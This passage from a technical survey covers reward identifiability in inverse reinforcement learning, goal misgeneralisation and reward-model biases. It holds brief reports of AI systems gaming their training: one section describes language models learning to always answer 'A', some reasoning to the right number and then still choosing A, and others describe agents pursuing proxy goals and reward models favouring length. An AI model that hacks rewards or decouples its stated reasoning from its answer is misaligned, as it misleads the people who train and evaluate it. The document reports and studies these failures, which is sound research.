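for every state and action. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if this is possible only when at least one of the functions is constant. The left side is a change to the reward that leaves behaviour in the first environment as it was (potential shaping again), and the right side is the same for the second environment. The condition therefore means that no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, is invisible in both. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies then fix the reward up to a constant, unless no single reward fits both.

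The proof assumes that the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factors, λ, and how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state of both environments. A learner who doesn't know λ, but knows it is the same in both environments, can still find the reward in units of λ. The reward must also be the same in both environments. A learner with more equations than unknowns can partly check this, because the equations will usually have no solution if the reward differs.

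### The rank condition

Checking every possible pair of functions is impractical. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one that a computer can check directly. Let |S| be the number of states, I the identity matrix, and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. For each action, put two blocks side by side,

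(I − γ₁T¹ₐ  I − γ₂T²ₐ),

and stack these rows of blocks on top of each other. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of columns that are independent of each other.

The matrix has 2|S| columns, but its rank is at most 2|S| − 1. Each row of a transition table sums to 1, so the matrix gives zero when every entry of v₁ is 1/(1 − γ₁) and every entry of v₂ is −1/(1 − γ₂). This combination corresponds to adding a constant to the reward. Only its multiples give zero when the rank is 2|S| − 1, but at any lower rank other combinations do too. Rolland and colleagues show that these others change the reward by more than a constant.

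For three environments, the test stacks a comparison of the first and second on a comparison of the first and third, and the resulting matrix must have rank 3|S| − 1. The third environment helps if it reveals a change to the reward that neither of the first two reveals.

Environments that differ at all often pass this test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. They also tried a grid of 100 squares in which the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. Raising the chance of this from 0.2 to 0.4 was enough to satisfy the condition, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. However, they used the exact policies in these tests, and a two-state example shows how much that matters.

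### A gardener whose actions slip

A gardener is either indoors or in the garden and has two actions, stay and swap. In the first environment, stay keeps the gardener in the same place and swap moves the gardener to the other. In the second, each action has the other's effect with probability p. The discount factor γ is the same in both environments.

The stacked matrix is four by four. It is simpler if we describe each value function by its average over the two places and the difference between its values there. Every entry for the averages is 1 − γ, so this part adds 1 to the rank whatever p is. The entries for the differences are as follows.

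| Action | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 − γ | 1 − γ + 2γp |
| Swap | 1 + γ | 1 + γ − 2γp |

The determinant of this block is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2γp) − (1 + γ)(1 − γ + 2γp) = −4γp.

When p = 0, the determinant is zero and the whole matrix has rank 2, so the reward remains undetermined. For any p above 0, the rank is 3, which is 2|S| − 1. Therefore, p = 0.01 satisfies the rank condition just as p = 0.5 does.

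For the learner, they are very different. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 1, and consider two gardeners. The garden lover gets a reward of 1 for every step spent in the garden. The creature of habit gets 0.9 for choosing "swap" indoors or "stay" in the garden, regardless of the outcome. In the first environment, both choose these actions 71.1% of the time. If p is 0.01 in the second environment, the creature of habit still chooses them 71.1% of the time, but the garden lover chooses them 70.7% of the time because they are now slightly less likely to lead to the garden.

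The learner has to detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points to tell an aim from a habit here. The next table gives the reward the learner would infer from three observed frequencies, if the garden lover's true frequency is 70.7%.

| Observed frequency | Extra reward for staying in the garden rather than indoors | Extra reward for swapping in the garden rather than indoors |
|---|---|---|
| 71.1% | 0.9 | −0.9 |
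| 70.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 70.3% | 1.1 | 2.9 |

An error of 0.4 percentage points in the frequency changes the value in the last column by 1.9, almost twice what the garden is worth. Even a learner who knew the first policy exactly would have to watch about 60,000 choices in the second environment to separate 70.7% from 71.1% by two standard errors.

Small errors in the assumptions are just as harmful. A creature of habit who is 2% noisier in the second environment than in the first also chooses the garden-bound actions 70.7% of the time, so the learner would mistake them for a garden lover. The learner also has to know p accurately. Rolland and colleagues show how much error estimated transition tables can contain and still guarantee the rank condition. In this example, the error in p can be about 0.004.

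Cao and colleagues anticipated the problem, noting that the stability of the answer depends mainly on the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. This ratio measures how much the equations can magnify errors, and it is about 200 when p = 0.01.

A perfectly optimal garden lover would be even harder to identify. They would choose the same actions in both environments for every p below 0.5, and so would a perfectly optimal creature of habit.

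### Changing only the discount factor

The two environments can share the same dynamics if the demonstrators differ in patience. Rolland and colleagues prove that two discount factors are enough exactly when the differences between the actions' transition tables, stacked vertically, have rank |S| − 1. The gardener's first environment meets this condition. An impatient garden lover with γ = 0.25 chooses the garden-bound actions 56.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for a more patient one, because most of the garden's benefit comes later. A creature of habit enjoys the action immediately, so it chooses those actions equally often at either discount factor.

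Cao and colleagues ran an experiment with ten states, five actions and a random reward. The rewards they inferred from one policy with a discount factor of 0.95 reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. They also proved that two discount factors are always enough in a standard one-dimensional control problem, where the reward is quadratic and actions affect the state linearly.

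A learner can't easily make a demonstrator less patient, but it can get the same effect by giving the task a chance of ending after each step. To bring a discount factor of 0.9 down to 0.25, that chance would have to be 72%. The demonstrator would also have to understand and believe this.

### Restricting the reward to features

The environments can also vary less if the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the parcel and the flowerbed. Rolland and colleagues add a column to the matrix for each feature and show that the learner can recover the weights exactly if the extended matrix has rank 2|S| + d. If some combination of the features gives a constant reward, the required rank is one lower and the constant remains unknown.

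They applied this to an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The firm's state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, giving 400 states. They prove that, because the firm can't influence its productivity, no number of environments can identify an unrestricted reward. In the two environments they compared, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. When they assumed that the reward depended only on sales, remaining capital and investment, the rank rose to 803, the rank now required, and they recovered the weights of 1, 1 and −1.

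This method prevents the learner from discovering that the assumption is wrong. If the learner assumes that only the gardener's location matters, the first environment alone is enough, and a frequency of 71.1% implies that the garden is worth 1. But the learner would reach the same conclusion about the creature of habit, who doesn't care about the garden.

### The second principal angle

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs a case in which the rank condition holds but the learner still infers the opposite of the true reward. The demonstrator prefers one of two states. In the first environment, the actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in one state changes the transition probabilities by an amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above 0. Yet a reward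 that penalises the preferred state explains the first policy perfectly and, if β is small, the second almost perfectly. An agent that maximises this reward does badly in a third environment, where the actions have a large effect on the next state.

They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for each action in each state. For each environment, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour there unaltered form a subspace with |S| dimensions. Principal angles describe how two such subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. It is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in any environment, so both subspaces contain that direction. The second principal angle is the smallest that remains once this shared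 direction is set aside.

The second angle is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If the angle is close to zero, some change to the reward is undetectable in one environment and barely detectable in the other, so only very precise data can rule that change out.

For the gardener, removing the constant leaves only one direction in each environment. These two directions are the columns of the block whose determinant is −4γp, so the angle between them is easy to calculate. The next table compares several choices of second environment. Its last column gives roughly how many of the garden lover's choices the learner needs to observe before their frequency is two standard errors from 71.1%.

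| Second environment | Determinant | Second principal angle | Garden lover's frequency | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | −0.036 | 0.6° | 70.7% | 60,000 |
| p = 0.1 | −0.36 | 6° | 67.3% | 600 |
| p = 0, γ = 0.25 | −1.3 | 28° | 56.2% | 44 |
| p = 0.5 | −1.8 | 42° | 50% | 22 |
| p = 1 | −3.6 | 84° | 28.9% | 5 |

The most informative environment swaps the effects of the two actions, so that someone who loves gardens has to do the opposite of what they did before. At p = 0.5 the two actions have the same effect. That environment is useless on its own but good as a second one, because any preference that remains must be for the action itself.

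### Transfer to any environment, or to a nearby one

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this angle to bound what the learner can lose by relying on the learned reward elsewhere. Suppose that, judged by the learned reward, each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best by at most ε̂. Then in any environment with the same states and actions, the policy that is best for the learned reward falls short of the best for the true reward by at most

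ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where θ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the demonstrator's noisiness and the range of possible rewards.

The proof is mostly trigonometry. Behaviour in the first environment confines the learned reward to a narrow strip that contains the true reward and runs along the directions that environment can't reveal. The second environment gives another strip, and the learned reward must lie where the two overlap. The overlap is a small square if the strips cross at a right angle, but a long, thin diamond if they are almost parallel, in which case the learned reward can be far from the true one, towards either end of the diamond.

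For the gardener, dividing by sin²(θ/2) multiplies the bound by about 40,000 when p = 0.01 and by about 8 when p = 0.5. In the version for ordinary entropy, two other factors grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With two actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, their product is about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that their conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary. The angle is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting an actual loss.

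An experiment tested the prediction on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra square. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. Stronger winds made the second principal angle larger. As the angle grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one and worked better both in a south wind and on a windless grid with the actions rearranged.

A reward learned in only one environment can still transfer to similar ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound depends on the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one. This angle is small when their transition probabilities are close. The bound uses the largest angle because every reward direction that matters in the new environment, including the worst-aligned one, must be almost detectable in the old one.

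In the gardener example, only one angle is nonzero, so the same number measures both how much a learner can learn from a new environment and how badly it could act there if it had never seen it. A learner would learn almost nothing new from an environment with p = 0.01, and for the same reason it can act well there without that experience. Mistaking the garden lover for a creature of habit would change the predicted frequency by only 0.4 points.

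Rolland and colleagues show that, for a learner who knows the demonstrators' policies perfectly, any reward that fits two environments also gives the best policy in a third if and only if watching a demonstrator in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. In their own windy grid, where the wind's direction is part of the state, no number of environments can identify the reward. But after they used demonstrators under four distributions of wind, adding a fifth did not narrow down the reward any further, and the learned reward gave the best policy under a distribution they hadn't used.

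### Learning from a limited number of demonstrations

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's windy-grid experiments used between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each environment. The number required for their guarantee grows as 1/ε̂², so dividing ε̂ by ten requires a hundred times as many demonstrations.

Two years later, in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) improved the rate for a single environment when rewards are weighted sums of features. They prove that the excess error in the learned behaviour, measured by how far its distribution of trajectories is from the demonstrator's, falls in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations, so reducing it to a tenth takes only ten times as many demonstrations. The squared error in the weights falls at the same rate. When the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can do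 better by more than a logarithmic factor.

This result measures each error in the weights by how strongly it affects behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place. An error that has no effect there counts as zero, even if it would matter a lot elsewhere. Learning faster in one environment therefore doesn't remove the need for a second one.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study reward transfer from one environment with expert demonstrations to a particular target environment. They resolve the ambiguity in the reward by assuming the learner already knows the average reward in each state under some reference policy, such as one that always takes the same action. They then study how errors in the estimated reward affect decisions in the target environment.

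The obvious method is to estimate the reward and then plan with it, but this carries any error from fitting the first environment directly into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the direct effect of this error but not the effect of misjudging the first environment's dynamics. They tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 episodes from the first environment and 25,000 from the target. Solving the equations together reduced the average squared error in the estimated values of the target's states from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from acting on the estimates fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

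The assumption about the reference policy matters more than the choice between these methods. Suppose a learner watches the garden lover only in the first environment and assumes that staying earns no reward in either place. The only reward that fits gives 9 for choosing swap indoors and −9 for choosing it in the garden. If the two actions then exchange effects, the learner will make the same mistake as with the missing key. It will predict that the garden lover still chooses swap indoors, even though swap now keeps them there.

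*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss in a new environment for a learner who can draw on several others. The bound has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The other doesn't shrink with more demonstrations, and depends on how heavily behaviour in the new environment relies on directions that none of the available environments reveals.

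The experiments used principal angles to construct sets of ten environments, some sets more varied than others. Each environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the learner saw 100 demonstrations. When all ten environments revealed the same things about the reward, cycling through them made little difference compared with watching just one. When every pair differed to a similar degree, cycling reduced the worst loss across a thousand new environments from 0.18 to 0.03. When some pairs differed much more than others, cycling reduced it only from 0.24 to 0.20, while picking each environment for the information it would add reduced it to 0.13.

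## How often aim and side effect must come apart in training data

In theory, one extra environment can be enough to separate an aim from a side effect, if the learner has exact data from it. But in training data, the cases that separate the two are usually a small minority, so a system can do well overall while ignoring them.

Some of the studies below concern agents trained on a reward, not learners who watch a demonstrator. Nobody has to infer the reward, because the designer chose it, but it is still uncertain which goal the agent will pursue after training. Suppose a delivery robot earns points only for handing over parcels, but every customer it meets in training lives behind a flowerbed. A robot that looks for customers would earn the same points as one that looks for flowerbeds, so the reward doesn't favour either. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in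 Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is the ambiguity Amin and Singh called experimental. A learner who watches a demonstrator can keep both explanations open, but a trained agent has to act one way or the other. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, with the coin always against a wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, though they still picked up some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline that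 ignored the coin got it in 55.5%.

Even "the end of the level" was ambiguous, because the agent could have learned to reach the wall or to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of its network that estimates how good a situation is gave the highest value to standing at the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

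Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. But 2% of 100,000 levels is still 2,000 levels.

The distance between the two goals in the separating levels also matters. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. Once the region has more than one square, the cheese is away from the corner square in at least half the levels. But the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because running to the corner still brought it close to the cheese. Less variation was enough in CoinRun, where Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere.

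### Rare levels and regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when levels that separate the aim from the side effect are too rare to matter. In one example, a mouse gets 1 point for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. Let α be the share of levels where the cheese is somewhere else. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. Training usually finds only a policy within some margin ε of the best one. If α is no larger than ε, the mouse that runs to the corner is within that margin, and training may stop there.

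If α is zero, even perfect training can produce a capable agent with the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this for cases where two goals have the same best policies throughout training but differ sharply elsewhere.

To address this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose training levels by regret, the value lost by not following the best policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner has an average regret of at most 0.01, but its regret in one of those levels can be 1. A training method that selects levels with high regret will therefore keep choosing those levels. In the ideal version, called minimax regret, an adversary always picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the agent learns to minimize that regret. A policy that plays every level perfectly has no regret, so a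 policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible loses at most ε in any level, however rare that level was in training.

They tested ordinary and regret-based training in three kinds of maze, with α between 0.001% and 10%. Under ordinary training, about 10% of levels had to be separating levels for the mouse to learn to ignore the corner. The mouse needed only about 1% when the wrong goal was a dish that usually held the cheese. It again needed about 10% in the third maze, where it collected keys to open chests and could wrongly learn to hoard keys.

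In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked when separating levels made up 1% of the training levels, and some worked with fewer. The strongest method edited existing levels to make similar ones and had access to the best possible score in each level. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of separating levels tested, including one in 100,000.

In practice, the best possible score is unknown, so regret-based training estimates it from the agent's best attempt so far. In the keys and chests environment, the separating levels had few chests, so the agent seldom got a high score by luck and the method underestimated its regret. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training. Regret-based training also needs a correct reward in the rare levels and some way of reaching them. When α was zero, it worked only if the edits could create separating levels.

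### Separating cases that come late

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built an analogue of CoinRun for language models by turning 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always A. Many models learned to choose A. When the options were in random order, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and then chose A, so they could still do the maths.

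The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept choosing the right answer, even though their training also contained no cases that separated the aim from the side effect. The number of such cases a system needs therefore depends partly on what it already tends to do.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the options shuffled. Some models recovered almost completely on maths. But on 50 questions from other subjects, two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time. A developer who tested them only on maths could have missed this.

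Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of order more systematically. They trained agents to find an object with a certain colour and shape in a maze, then retrained most of them on a second object. Across 108 agents, the features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second object had neither. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the agents came to value the new shape much less than they otherwise would have. An agent that can already succeed by following the colour has little reason to learn anything about shape, even though the second stage shows, in principle, that the old shape was never essential.

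### More comparisons, same mistake

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied learners that infer a reward from choices, which is closer to watching a demonstrator. A simulated person compared pairs of robot movements using a known reward. A neural network learned a reward that predicted these choices, and a robot then trained on the learned reward. The table gives the robot's success rate for three amounts of data and for training on the true reward.

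| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

With the most data, the learned rewards predicted between 93% and 98% of choices in new pairs, so the usual test gave no warning. The mistakes came from features that happened to go along with success:

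- In the reaching task, fast arm movements went with slightly higher reward in the data. The robot folded its arm and spun.
- In the feeding task, nearly every movement approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, instead of closer to the mouth, so the robot moved it past the mouth and behind the person's head.
- In the scratching task, the network gave too much weight to the movements of two joints, and the robot twirled the end of its arm.

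Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's speed, helped a lot with reaching. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth misled the network, and the task depends on that input.

More data helped with feeding but made little difference to success in the other two tasks. The increase in data is also smaller than it looks. Tien and colleagues made the 780 comparisons by pairing up 40 movements and the 52,326 by pairing up 324, so the learner got 67 times as many comparisons but only about 8 times as many movements. If few movements go behind the person's head, comparing the same movements in new pairs won't add more of them.

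Tien and colleagues also tried collecting data where the learned reward was going wrong. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 movements from the latest robot, added comparisons involving them, and trained further. The robots still performed poorly. This preliminary test suggests that targeted examples aren't always enough. In the scratching task, the network may have been unable to learn what counts as a scratch. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues gave it a ready-made signal for a successful scratch.

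### Long answers and good answers

Developers of language models face the same problem with reward models, which are programs that score answers. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one was preferred, and developers then use its scores to train a language model. The aim is a good answer, and length and neat formatting are often side effects of writing one carefully.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the longer answer is preferred in 56–63% of pairs in public datasets. The shorter answer is therefore at least as good in about two pairs in five, a far larger share of separating cases than the mice needed. Yet reward models trained on such data develop a strong preference for length from this mild imbalance, probably because length is easier to detect than quality. When a model can't detect which answer is better, guessing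 the longer one improves its predictions.

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in plainer and richer styles, to test their reward model trained in the ordinary way. The model picked the right answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the richer style, but 42.4% of the time when the wrong answer did.

One remedy is to make pairs that differ in as little as possible. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method called Crome that does this in three steps:

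1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer to the question good, such as accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse, changing as little else as it can. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
2. The method takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither is now any use, so the reward model learns to score them equally.
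3. It keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The second step deals with side effects that the rewriting can't avoid. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the pair from the first step can't show which change earned the higher score. The second step puts the same two answers under an unrelated question, where they still differ in length but no longer in quality. This separates the side effect from the aim, and nobody has to list the possible side effects beforehand.

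With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method of adding pairs, reached 82.5%. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that leave the meaning unchanged. A version without the tied pairs did worse than all the versions that had them.

Later results for pairs of this general kind are less encouraging. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) targets its rewritten pairs at specific biases, noting that untargeted ones can be too similar to one another to help. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) further trained five existing reward models on pairs built by changing one attribute, such as length or confidence. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the richer style, rose by only 2.0 points on average, with changes ranging from a 7.1-point gain for one model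 to a 0.8-point drop for another. Liu and colleagues' own method, which directly edits the models' final scoring layer, raised accuracy by 8.3 points. The extra training was a baseline for that method, so they may have put less effort into optimizing it.

### Share, number or selection

No single share of training cases that separate the aim from the side effect works for every system. The larger Qwen2.5 models needed none, the mice needed between 1% and 10%, and reward models still favour long answers at 40%.

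The effect of the absolute number of separating levels is harder to judge, because most experiments change the number and the share together. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained some mice for much longer in the maze with the dish, so the mice met more separating levels while the share stayed the same. This made ordinary training only slightly more reliable.

The evidence for selection is stronger. Wang and colleagues kept their reward model's training pairs and changed only their weights. They estimated how increasing a pair's weight would affect the model's errors on each part of RM-Bench, then calculated the weights that should make the model less reliant on style. After retraining, accuracy rose by 14.2 points where style favoured the wrong answer and fell by 14.0 points where it favoured the right one, shrinking the gap between the two from 45 points to 17. Where the styles matched,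 accuracy fell by 1.5 points, so the model relied less on style but was no better at recognising a right answer.

Selection works partly by changing the share of training data in which the aim and the side effect separate. Regret-based training can make the agent play a rare level often, and reweighting gives some pairs more weight. Both need a measure that identifies the right cases, which is why poor estimates of regret did so much damage in the maze with the keys.

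Selecting against one side effect can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on maths answers, comparing a wrong answer with a short or a long version of a correct one. An older model gave higher scores to the long versions. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove that bias, penalised length and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

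Separating quality from length does not separate it from other features. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model with a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and it got more factual questions wrong. The same training without the penalty caused neither the overconfidence nor the extra errors. They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish this outcome from a real improvement, even for someone who knows the true reward. Developers therefore have to check the answers that the language model gives after training for side effects other than the one they set out to remove. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had passed such a check.

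## Choosing the next environment for a demonstration

Wang and colleagues could only reweight the pairs of answers they already had, but a learner who watches a demonstrator can often choose the environment for the next demonstration. Villin and colleagues point out that this makes sense when the environment is easy to change and demonstrations are hard to get. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

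A learner that could freely redesign the dynamics would find every reward by bisection. Most learners have only a limited set of environments and need a rule for picking the most useful one. Proposed rules differ mainly in how they measure usefulness.

### Ruling out as many rewards as possible

Amin and Singh proposed a greedy rule for choosing environments when the demonstrator is perfect. The learner keeps the set of rewards that fit every demonstration so far and measures the set by its volume. To score an environment, it works out how the demonstrator might behave there under each remaining reward, and how much volume observing each behaviour would remove. The score is the smallest of these amounts, which is the guaranteed reduction. The learner then watches the demonstrator in the environment with the highest score, discards the rewards that no longer fit, and repeats.

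Suppose the courier's town can build only three detours around the flowerbed, with 2, 3 or 12 extra steps. The learner knows that w, the courier's value for crossing the bed, is between −16 and 16. The true value is still −5.5. With one unknown, volume is the width of the range.

| Range for w | Certain reduction, 2 steps | Certain reduction, 3 steps | Certain reduction, 12 steps | Detour chosen | Courier's choice |
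|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −16 to 16 | 14 | 13 | 4 | 2 steps | around |
| −16 to −2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 steps | through |
| −12 to −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 steps | around |

The learner ends with a range of −12 to −3, which none of the three detours can narrow further. If every whole-number detour were available, the same rule would always pick the middle of the range, as bisection does.

Amin and Singh prove that the greedy rule, which chooses one environment at a time, can't do much worse than the best possible plan, even though two environments could be more useful together than either looks alone. Their proof relies on diminishing returns (submodularity). An observation removes no more volume later than it would have earlier, because previous observations may already have excluded some of the same rewards.

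Let OPT be the volume that the best plan can guarantee to remove with n environments. As long as the greedy learner has removed less than OPT, some environment is certain to remove at least 1/n of the shortfall. After B environments, the shortfall is therefore at most

OPT × (1 − 1/n)^B ≤ OPT × e^(−B/n).

The greedy learner needs at most 24 environments to come within 1% of the best plan for five. The guarantee also holds if the learner weights the volume by a prior, so that ruling out a more plausible reward counts for more.

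Calculating these scores exactly is usually impractical. In an experiment with 100-square mazes, Amin and Singh drew ten random mazes in each round, estimated their scores using 1,000 rewards sampled from the remaining set, and used the maze with the best score. The learner could change the mazes only by adding walls. As before, one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1.

They compared this with two ways of choosing mazes at random. One placed each possible wall with probability ½. The other varied the density of walls between rows and columns, so that some rows were almost open. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's largest error on any square averaged 0.27, while the better of the two random methods had an error of 0.97. The greedy learner had reached that level after 16 mazes. With the single maze described earlier, the error was above 5.

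The lesser squares are worth 1, so a learner with an error of 0.97 could easily mistake one for a worthless square, while an error of 0.27 is small enough to tell them apart. The random methods also seemed to have stopped improving, perhaps because they had already learned what they could from their typical mazes. The greedy learner drew its ten candidates from the same distribution as the second random method, so it had no better mazes to choose from.

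Narrowing the set of possible rewards still leaves the choice of which one to use. To make that choice, Amin and Singh extended Ng and Russell's rule of thumb to several environments. Their results were similar when the weight of the penalty on large rewards was much smaller than 1, but a weight of about 1 started to push every estimate to zero.

### Counting the cost of a mistake

Volume gives all unknown rewards equal weight, even if some hardly matter. Suppose some of the courier's paths have a stretch of gravel, and walking on it is worth between −1 and 1 to the courier. The learner can test either the flowerbed or the gravel by offering two equally long routes that differ only in whether they cross it. Both tests halve the volume of the remaining set, so the greedy rule ranks them equally, even though the learner can lose far more by misjudging the flowerbed.

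Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score environments by this kind of loss. Their learner has a belief, which gives a probability to each possible reward R. The score of an environment T is its Bayesian regret,

min over π of the average over R of [V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)],

where V* is the best value possible in T under R, and V is the value of the policy π there. In words, the learner finds the policy with the lowest expected loss in that environment and calculates how much it still expects to lose. It then watches the demonstrator wherever that loss is greatest.

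This policy is easier to find than it looks from the formula. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the lowest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward under the learner's belief.

Suppose every w between −16 and 16 is equally likely for the flowerbed. A learner choosing between the two routes can only guess, so it is wrong half the time. The courier loses 8 on average when the learner is wrong, so the regret is 4. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the gravel. Each test of the flowerbed halves its regret, so the learner would run four before the gravel became equally worth testing.

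Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if every environment has a regret of zero, the average reward already gives the best policy in all of them. The learner can then stop, even if it is still unsure of some rewards. Unlike the volume rule, their rule never uses a demonstration to learn the reward of a place that no sensible policy would visit in any of the available environments.

### Three goals and some lava

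The first version of their method, ED-BIRL, combines this score with Bayesian IRL, which updates the probability of each reward after every demonstration. They tried it in a maze with three goals worth 1 each and patches of lava worth −1. The learner could add, remove and move obstacles, but could not change the goals or the lava. It received two demonstrations in each of three mazes.

In a fixed maze, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the other two. Placing obstacles at random also failed to reveal all three. ED-BIRL chose mazes that led the demonstrator to goals the learner hadn't yet found. After three mazes, it had found all the goals and most of the lava.

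In a second layout, ED-BIRL again found all three goals, while the fixed and random mazes revealed only one. Even after eight random mazes, the learner hadn't found every goal, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had kept obstacles away from the starting corner so that the demonstrator could always get out.

These mazes are illustrations, but ED-BIRL was also tested more broadly on randomly generated environments, each with 50 states and four actions. Averaged over five such problems, the rewards it learned led to smaller losses in 500 new environments than rewards learned from demonstrations in a fixed environment or in random ones. ED-BIRL even did slightly better in the original environment than a learner that had seen all its demonstrations there.

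Sampling rewards is too slow for tasks with continuous movement, so Kleine Buening and colleagues designed a second version, ED-AIRL, around the adversarial IRL method of Fu and colleagues. It works like this:

1. The learner estimates a separate reward from the demonstrations in each environment it has used.
2. It estimates a joint reward from all the demonstrations together. This reward depends only on the state, but the learner also fits a separate shaping term for each environment, so that shaping in one doesn't distort the joint estimate.
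3. For each candidate environment, it trains a policy on the joint reward. It then judges this policy by each separate reward and compares it with the best policy for that reward.
4. It chooses the environment where the joint reward's policy loses most in total.

The separate estimates are a rough substitute for a proper belief, because they can disagree due to estimation errors as well as real ambiguity. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found this type of inference unstable.

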